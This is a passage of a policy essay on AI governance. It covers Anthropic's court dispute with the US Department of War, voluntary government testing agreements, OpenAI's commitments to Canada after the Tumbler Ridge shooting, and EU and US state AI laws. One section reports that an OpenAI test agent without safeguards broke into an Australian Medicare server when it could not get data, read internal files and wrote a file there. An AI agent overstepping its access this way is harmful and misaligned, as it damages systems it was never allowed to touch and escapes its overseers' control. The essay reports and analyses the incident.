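On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request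 was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a company set the limits?

The government's objection is serious, because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers would have to follow many private policies that companies could change at any time, and a company with worse values than Anthropic's could refuse to help defend an ally. A defence official testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a company's approval.

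Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he argues that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over how the military lawfully uses it. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Thayer's argument gives the department a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does much less to justify banning contractors from unrelated business with the company. When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

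The argument that elected officials should decide also supports Congress more than Hegseth, who was not elected. If the department doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, Congress could prohibit the forms that existing law doesn't cover, and the department would lose nothing it says it wants. Elected legislators would then set the limits, which would apply to every supplier. Congress has at least considered a related issue. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

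Until legislators act, a company's refusal may be the only specific limit. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) argues that governance should let companies refuse unsafe uses or place conditions on them. But Anthropic's terms show how little protection a company can offer by itself. The terms were only contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company's limits can also exclude the same people a government excludes. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have helped the patients of the invented clinic.

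### The executive and the institutions that check it

Defenders of state-based governance have a strong reply to all these cases. The executive (the ministers, departments and agencies that carry out policy) caused the harm, but other parts of the state exposed it and provided the remedy. Australian judges found Robodebt unlawful, and the Royal Commission established who had known what. In the Netherlands, an ombudsman, a parliamentary committee and a data-protection authority did similar work. Anthropic took its dispute to court, where a state-appointed judge ruled that the government had violated the constitution.

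In this debate, "the state" can therefore mean either the executive or a set of institutions that check one another. The claim that governments can't be trusted with AI and the claim that only states can guarantee rights can both be true, because the first is usually about the executive and the second is usually about courts and legislatures.

Probably only the state could have provided these remedies. No company could have cancelled the debts that the Australian government claimed from its citizens, and no international body could have compelled Australian officials to testify. This supports relying on the state to protect people. It also supports keeping the state as a duty-bearer, because a duty is worth more when courts can enforce it against ministers than when ministers are left to enforce it themselves.

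The reply is weaker on speed and prevention. Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy public criticism began. Dutch courts wrongly sided with the government for years, and parliament had passed the harsh law in the first place. Institutions that check one another can share a prejudice, in this case that people on benefits are likely to cheat. The Royal Commission found that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule and warned that preventing a repeat would depend on "the will of the government of the day", according to the text in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

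The checks on Robodebt started because claimants appealed, lawyers took on cases and journalists kept asking questions. Human-security advocates can fairly say that this is what they mean by empowerment. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include one that fits their approach, that Services Australia, the welfare agency, should design its policies with emphasis on the people they are meant to serve.

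### Where the checks are weak

Robodebt's victims knew that something had happened to them because they received debt notices, but a person under secret surveillance can't appeal a decision she has never heard of or talk to a journalist about it. The checks that eventually worked for welfare are therefore likely to work less well for national security, where the new AI laws also have their exclusions.

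Judges are also more cautious in military matters. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Department of War's designation of Anthropic, it weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could afford to keep litigating, but the people whom its limits on the use of its AI were meant to protect were not parties to the case.

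Australia and the Netherlands are also favourable examples, since both have independent courts and a free press, and their institutions documented the cases well. The Global Index on Responsible AI found government misuse in 35 countries, but it may have missed misuse in countries with weaker institutions because nobody there could investigate it.

If the courts obey the president and the auditor reports to the minister, giving the government more authority over AI may make that government more dangerous. A foreign donor who trains a ministry's staff to use AI should therefore also consider paying for legal aid, an independent auditor or a complaints office, and in some countries should fund only those. International courts can help a little. The European Court of Human Rights accepts cases from individuals, but only against its member states, and a government that ignores its own judges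 may also ignore international ones.

A supplier's refusal to sell, which the UN Guiding Principles treat as a last resort, also matters more in these countries. Another company may take the contract, so refusing gives people lasting protection only if other suppliers also refuse or their home governments restrict the sale.

Suppose the government of the clinic's country asks the AI company for its users' conversation logs, to find the gang behind the attack. If a judge has to approve the request and limit it to the suspects, the company has good reason to cooperate. If the government also hunts dissidents and no judge can refuse the request, handing over everyone's logs could put more people in danger than the attack did.

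## What agreements between developers and governments deliver

AI companies and governments often negotiate in advance what they will tell each other. The resulting agreements are usually voluntary, so each side must expect to gain something. The government gets to examine models it could not otherwise see. The company gets expert testing, regular contact with officials, and perhaps an argument to legislators against regulating it.

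### How a testing agreement works

Most of the published American agreements concern testing. With the company whose model the criminals used against the invented clinic, a testing agreement might work like this:

1. The company and a government institute sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each intends to do and usually creates no legal obligation.
2. Some weeks before release, the company gives the institute access to the model. It may include a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards.
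3. The institute tests for the harms that the agreement covers. It might ask the model to find flaws in software like the clinic's.
4. The institute sends its results to the company and perhaps to other agencies. The clinic's government hears about them only if somebody decides to tell it.
5. The company changes the model, delays it or releases it as planned.

If a company releases a model despite a bad test result, an institute without regulatory power can complain or stop cooperating, but it can't block the release. Another part of the government might have the legal power to do so. In June 2026 the US government already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but when officials failed to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, they turned to export controls.

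### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest improvements. NIST described the scope broadly as "a range of risk areas".

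OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement and wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". California's legislature had just passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that a company would have faced penalties for violating the bill but would face none for breaking its memorandum.

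After the institute became CAISI and took on a mission centred on national security, it renegotiated the two agreements to match. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the arrangement now works:

- Developers often supply models with reduced or missing safeguards.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part, and a group of specialists from several agencies gives CAISI regular feedback.
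- Some tests can take place in classified environments.
- The results inform "voluntary product improvements" and help the government judge how the United States compares with its competitors.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot of access, given that CAISI cannot require companies to provide it. But the figure includes tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many found a serious problem or led a company to change its plans.

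Neither of NIST's announcements sets out the agreements' terms, so outsiders can't tell how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether it can leave the agreement without notice, or whether it must respond to a warning. The word "voluntary" suggests the company makes the final decision on any changes.

President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that created a framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, since he had revoked President Biden's AI order 17 months earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government imposed its compulsory restrictions on Fable 5, so the voluntary framework did not yet give officials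 what they wanted in an emergency.

In early August the White House met with the large AI companies to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, writes that the government is keeping the resulting rules to itself, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. A small developer can hardly prepare for a review whose rules it has not seen, while its larger rivals attended the meeting.

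### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page public accord. Its four layers all sit inside the company or work for it:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
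3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord names "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also names models that hack or enter technical systems in ways nobody intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. Because "areas like" leaves room for other threats, a company could add discrimination or harm to children to its own list, but the accord doesn't require it to.

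None of the four layers gives the government a model to test or a report to read. The auditor reports to the board, and the public may never learn what it found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Two auditors could therefore apply different tests to the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the accord.

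The accord's premise is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This is close to the developer-first position, but the accord does not impose the legal duties that supporters of that position want.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though the signatories accept that its measures might later become law. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the event without signing the accord.

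A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that the claim mattered to their choices. The commission has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including promises that no law required them to make.

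If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its model when no auditor had examined it, the commission would have a fairly strong case. The case would be much weaker if the company hired an auditor but did little about the findings, because the accord sets no deadline and does not define "robust" controls. The company's lawyers would also argue that a general pledge made beside the president is not a claim about a product. Even if the commission won, the usual result for a first deception is an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. Individuals cannot sue under the commission's statute, so they would depend on officials to bring the case.

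### What Canada obtained after Tumbler Ridge

Canada hosts none of the leading frontier developers, but in early 2026 it obtained promises from OpenAI. On 10 February an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. Six of them died at the secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

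Ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February, and the justice minister threatened legislation. Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) explained that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before contacting the police. The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

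O'Leary made four commitments. OpenAI would:

- work with the Canadian government and experts on its criteria for referring users to the police;
- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to help in their own country or region;
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

Altman then spoke with Solomon on 4 March. According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), the minister announced that OpenAI would also report on its new systems for finding high-risk users and consider how to involve Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts in reviewing difficult cases. He said the company would re-examine accounts it had previously flagged and pass any it had missed to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police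 force. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the talks but did not specifically confirm this last promise. The four commitments in O'Leary's letter are therefore better established than the minister's longer list.

Solomon also asked Canada's AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise him. On 10 April he said the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he said the process was not finished and the institute was still settling what it would receive. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quotes him as saying the government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold". He wanted to understand it before regulating. Waiting was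 a sensible way to write good law, but it let OpenAI influence when it would be regulated, because the company held the information the government was waiting for.

OpenAI gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations to the RCMP but refused to share them with British Columbia's government, the province's attorney general said when she announced a lawsuit in California on 21 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province wants the logs, changes to ChatGPT and money for costs that include the emergency response and a new school. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers thought the shooter posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

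British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the documents in September. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked a court to review the order. The company may have good legal reasons for resisting, but its promise of an "ongoing partnership" with federal and provincial governments did not settle what those governments were entitled to see.

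### The cost of reporting users to the police

Reporting more users to the police also creates risks for people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI had an interest in defending its decision, but it raised a real problem when it argued that too much reporting could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026).

Some invented figures show its size. Suppose a country has 10 million ChatGPT users, of whom 50 are planning serious violence.

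| Rule for reporting | Planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 80% of planners, wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 others | 40 | about 1,000 | about 4% |
| Looser: finds 90% of planners, wrongly reports 1 in 2,000 others | 45 | about 5,000 | about 1% |

The looser rule leads to reports on five more dangerous people and about 4,000 more harmless ones. The harmless people would include novelists and teenagers describing an angry fantasy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. Questioning harmless people might be acceptable if a trained officer does it and it helps prevent a massacre, but an armed raid can kill someone. People who fear being reported may also stop telling anyone, including the chatbot, that they are thinking about violence or suicide.

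O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user might be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. A flexible rule can catch such cases, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Outsiders cannot check that judgement unless the company publishes the rule and the results.

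When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. If the company refers a user to the authorities on its own initiative, no judge reviews the case first. OpenAI's published figures mostly cover government requests. From July to December 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one. These figures don't include referrals.

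If OpenAI wrongly reports someone, that person also needs courts that can restrain the police, so companies should not offer Canada's arrangement to every government that asks for it.

### The agreements compared

The American and Canadian agreements differ in what they cover, but they give the people they affect little or nothing to rely on.

| | US memoranda, August 2024 | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Commitments to Canada, February and March 2026 |
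|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus new terms for OpenAI and Anthropic | President Trump and six companies | OpenAI and Canada's AI minister |
| Harms covered | Safety risks in a range of areas | Mainly risks to national security | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | Violence by users, and users in distress |
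| Publication | NIST announced the purpose, not the terms | NIST announced the purpose and the number of evaluations; some tests can be classified | The text is public; audit reports need not be | OpenAI's letter is public; the full referral criteria are not |
| Enforcement | No penalty announced | No penalty announced | None in the accord; the FTC might act on a deceptive claim | None, apart from the threat of new law |
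| What affected people can obtain | No remedy announced | No remedy announced | No remedy | Directions to local help, but no compensation |

Altman did apologise to the people of Tumbler Ridge, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. Some families may value the apology, but they had to sue for compensation, and by September there were 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting. British Columbia's chief coroner also ordered an inquest that will consider the role of AI, which may give families answers that the agreement did not.

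### Speed, access and trust

Defenders of these agreements can point out that they work quickly. O'Leary's letter came 16 days after the shooting. At the end of April, the Canadian government had still not decided whether its promised bill on online harms would cover chatbots. A law would bind OpenAI more firmly, but only measures already in place could help a teenager in distress in March.

Agreements also give governments access to models before release. A statute could require this, but CAISI has tested unreleased models without their safeguards even though it has no such statute. A developer has to trust an institute a good deal to share a model in that state, since a leak could put a dangerous system in criminals' hands. A developer that expected a fine for each problem found might provide only what the law required and bring lawyers to every meeting, so an institute that only advises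 may learn more.

This is a good argument for keeping some testing separate from punishment, but it doesn't show that the whole arrangement has to be voluntary. Aviation authorities in several countries protect pilots who report their own mistakes but can still ground unsafe aircraft.

The Canadian case also shows that a government can influence a foreign developer without hosting it. But Canada is rich, and its ministers could summon OpenAI's executives and credibly threaten to legislate. It also had money to spend. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's efforts to win business from a government programme that is investing $2 billion in computing for AI, including a meeting between its lobbyist and Solomon. The government of the invented clinic's country has no such programme and might struggle to get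 a reply to its letter.

Canada's buying power may also give ministers a reason to go easy on the company. A minister who wants an AI company both to invest in the country and to admit its failures has to decide how hard to press it. There is no public evidence that Solomon gave way for this reason, and he openly criticised OpenAI. But any minister who both promotes an industry and negotiates its safeguards faces this conflict.

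### Secrecy, exit and people outside the agreement

Critics object to the secrecy of these arrangements. Tests that concern weapons require some secrecy, but an institute can report that a model failed a test, and that it passed a second one after the developer fixed the fault, without explaining how to exploit the fault. If the institute publishes nothing, hospitals that use the model can't tell whether it passed, and voters can't judge whether their government acted on what it knew.

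A company can also leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive. It is most likely to leave when a rival is about to release a better model or the government wants a long delay, which is when the public most needs the agreement to hold. Reputation gives some protection, because leaving would attract attention. But if the terms are secret, a company can stop doing a difficult part of what it agreed to without anyone outside noticing.

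The clinic's patients also have a problem with standing, the right to bring a claim. People who did not sign a contract usually can't enforce it unless the parties meant to give them that right, and a memorandum of understanding usually isn't a contract. If the company had promised the institute to fix any serious hacking risk and then released the model without doing so, the patients could not sue over the promise. They might use it as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim, if they could get hold of it.

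Supporters of the agreements reply that nobody would sign a voluntary agreement that let millions of strangers sue. They are probably right about most developers, which is a reason to put the strongest rights into law. Agreements could still include weaker protections that companies might accept.

### Clauses that would serve people

A government that took people as the referent object could ask for terms like these:

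- The tests cover harm to people as well as threats to the state. For the clinic, that means asking whether the model helps to attack common medical software, including the old versions that poor hospitals use. For a chatbot, it means long conversations with distressed users in several languages.
- The company delivers the model at least 30 days before release, and answers every serious finding in writing. If it releases the model over the institute's objection, both publish a short statement of their reasons.
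- The institute warns governments outside the agreement when a model creates a danger they can prepare for. The clinic's government would not need the test itself, only advice to update the software and print the patients' records.
- Neither side can leave without six months' notice, and the duty to report dangerous flaws continues after the agreement ends.
- Anyone harmed can complain to an independent person who can see the test results and must reply. This is less than a right to sue, but the refugee at the clinic could use it without being a citizen or a customer.
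- If the company refers users to the police, it publishes its criteria and the number of referrals, and outside experts regularly review a sample. It tells people about a referral once doing so would no longer endanger anyone.

Companies would resist some of these more than others. The delivery date adds little burden if they already share models early. Publishing a disagreement could embarrass a company, which is largely why it would work. The company could still release the model, but it would at least have to explain itself to customers and insurers.

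Warning other governments about a flaw risks leaks, because each additional recipient might tell criminals before hospitals can repair it. Security researchers deal with this by telling the software's maker first and everyone else after a fixed period. The same approach could work here, although countries with few technicians would need more time.

### How to tell whether an agreement changed a release

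The number of evaluations measures an institute's activity. But to show that an agreement with a developer protected anyone, a researcher would need to know what the developer would have done without it.

Suppose an institute has tested 40 models and found serious flaws in 12. The developers fixed 9 of those models before release, but their own staff had already found the flaws in 6 of the 9 and scheduled the fixes, so the agreement improved 3 releases. That could be an excellent result if one of the 3 models would have helped somebody make a weapon, or a poor one if the flaws in all 3 were minor and the institute had missed something worse.

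A convincing record would include the release date and safeguards the company had planned before the test, the institute's finding, the flaws the company already knew about, what it changed, and the result of a second test. The institute could record this at the time and publish it a year later with the dangerous details removed. Records of cases where nothing changed would be just as important, because otherwise an institute could publish only its successes.

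The best public evidence so far is NIST's September 2025 announcement that OpenAI and Anthropic had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of work by CAISI and the British institute. Both companies described the improvements on their own blogs. This is fairly good evidence that such cooperation can make products safer, though everyone involved had a reason to present it as a success. The evidence doesn't show that any company has delayed or cancelled a release because of an agreement.

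Canada's commitments need the same scrutiny. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun changing its referral criteria several months before the letter, so the February meeting can't have caused all the improvement. She said the ministers had asked for the direct contacts with Canadian police, which makes those contacts the clearest gain from the negotiation. To find out whether they help, the public would need to know how many users OpenAI has referred through them, how many of those users the police considered dangerous, and what happened to the rest. OpenAI and the RCMP could publish this information without naming anyone.

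## What national regulators can reach

The legal powers of national regulators protect people from foreign AI systems only if those powers reach the companies that build the systems. OpenAI had earlier failed to tell Canada about a dangerous user. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that the company was testing broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to report it. No Australian authority noticed the break-in, and none had the power to make OpenAI disclose it.

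### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server behind Medicare's statistics portal. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. In Australia it was already the early morning of 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes this account from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

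TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and security staff found the message in a routine check the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

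| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August: OpenAI has not noticed the break-in | 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
| 11 August to 10 September: OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 30 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September: Services Australia has the email, but the prime minister's office has not heard | 9 days | A staffed contact point for AI incidents |

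OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for most of the 84 days before the email. Australian firms already have to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from the day of discovery, the delay would have fallen only from 84 days to 57. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for intrusions, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

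OpenAI's later conduct supports this. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours.

Kwon apologised for the Medicare case and said staff had waited because they wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without the company's email.

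### Whose data, and which law

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and the portal mainly gives researchers aggregate statistics. Other Australian breaches did far more direct harm to individuals than the Medicare case. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists an attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people.

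The better reason to worry is that the same behaviour could cause harm elsewhere. An agent that breaks into a server when it can't get an answer, and then writes a file there, could damage a clinic's allergy records.

Australian law gave nobody a clear way to respond. Its privacy rules require the organisation that holds the personal information to report a data breach, and OpenAI held none of Medicare's personal information. The AI Safety Institute has only advisory powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a mandatory rule, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

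Australia's criminal hacking offences cover attacks launched abroad that take effect in the country, so proving intent is harder than establishing jurisdiction. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't intend anything. A prosecutor would have to attribute intention or knowledge to the company, for something it may not have directed or foreseen.

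The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question, so this is not established.

### The regulator Australia plans

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. It would be able to penalise companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, and the regulator would impose the fines. Although access would be compulsory, this separation might keep some of the openness that voluntary testing depends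 on.

The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose findings it has not published. Some are weaker than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one under which the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Under another, officials would explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

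A third proposal, a "failure to prevent" offence, would spare prosecutors from having to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. A company would commit the offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has a similar offence for bribery of foreign officials. The proposed test resembles a state's duty of due diligence, except that it would bind the company directly and carry a criminal penalty.

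The bill is due in parliament in 2027. OpenAI has promised to do better, but for now no Australian AI law requires it to.

### Europe's two timetables

The EU's AI Act already gives a public authority most of the powers Australia wants. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can:

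- demand documents and information;
- evaluate the model itself, and ask for access to its source code;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

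A separate set of duties covers high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives benefits. The maker must check data quality and keep technical records. The employer or agency must tell people that it is using the system on them and assign a person who can overrule it. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

| | General-purpose models | Hiring, benefits and similar uses | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
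|---|---|---|---|
| Who is mainly bound | The developer | The system's maker, and the employer or agency using it | The product's maker |
| Original start of duties | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Start after the 2026 amendment | Unchanged | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly for practical reasons. The technical standards setting out how companies can comply were late, and so was the Commission's own guidance. Several member states had not yet named the authorities that would supervise compliance. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European companies.

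The missing standards are a fair reason for some delay. A small firm can't easily show that its data are good enough if nobody has said what good enough means. But the delay harms people who apply for jobs or benefits, who had no part in causing it.

A woman rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 can still use data-protection and discrimination law. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration over its childcare benefits model before the AI Act existed. But the Act won't yet help her find out what happened, because the employer has no duty under it yet to keep the system's logs or explain the system's role. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so the sixteen-month delay means more systems will be exempt.

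Lawmakers originally set August 2026 for both the Commission's enforcement powers and the duties on AI in hiring and benefits. The later date for those duties therefore doesn't quite show, as human-security advocates could argue, that lawmakers care more about frontier models than about ordinary people. Supervising a few dozen model developers is also much easier than supervising every employer and welfare office in 27 countries. Whatever the motive, the people nearest to the harm wait longest for protection, and harm from a welfare ministry's use of AI is the sort that the Act, which already excludes national security, was meant to cover.

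The AI Act probably would not have required a report if OpenAI's agent had broken into a European ministry instead. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product's release, though lawyers could argue that the duties on the largest models begin during development. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Reading the settings of a statistics server probably falls outside all of these.

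### American state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so some states have passed their own laws for frontier developers. The best known are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's definitions closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Harm it is mainly about | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | Largely the same |
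| Deadline for reporting an incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who may seek penalties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What a harmed person can obtain under the law | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

California's definition also covers only harm caused in certain ways. The model must have given expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A biased hiring system would not qualify. The attack on the invented clinic probably wouldn't either, because it had too few victims and a human gang was in charge.

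California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's law mostly doesn't. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such models, which included the Medicare agent. But SB 53 requires an incident report only in a few situations, such as when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way, the company would not have had to report the incident to California either.

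SB 53 does not say that the people killed or injured must be Californians, so a disaster in Kenya could count. But the Kenyan victims would have to rely on an official elected by Californians to enforce the law, or sue under a different one. Employees can sue under SB 53 itself if their company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. This protection may be one of the law's most useful provisions for people abroad, because an employee can reveal something that a foreign regulator didn't know to ask about.

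The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable because, he told the Guardian, it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". His point applies more to California's penalties than to Europe's. Still, both state laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, which the White House Accord does not.

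### A rights committee asks for a regulator

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing the severe risks that AI poses to human rights. Like human-security advocates, the committee therefore wants the law to protect individuals, but it still wants the state to provide that protection.

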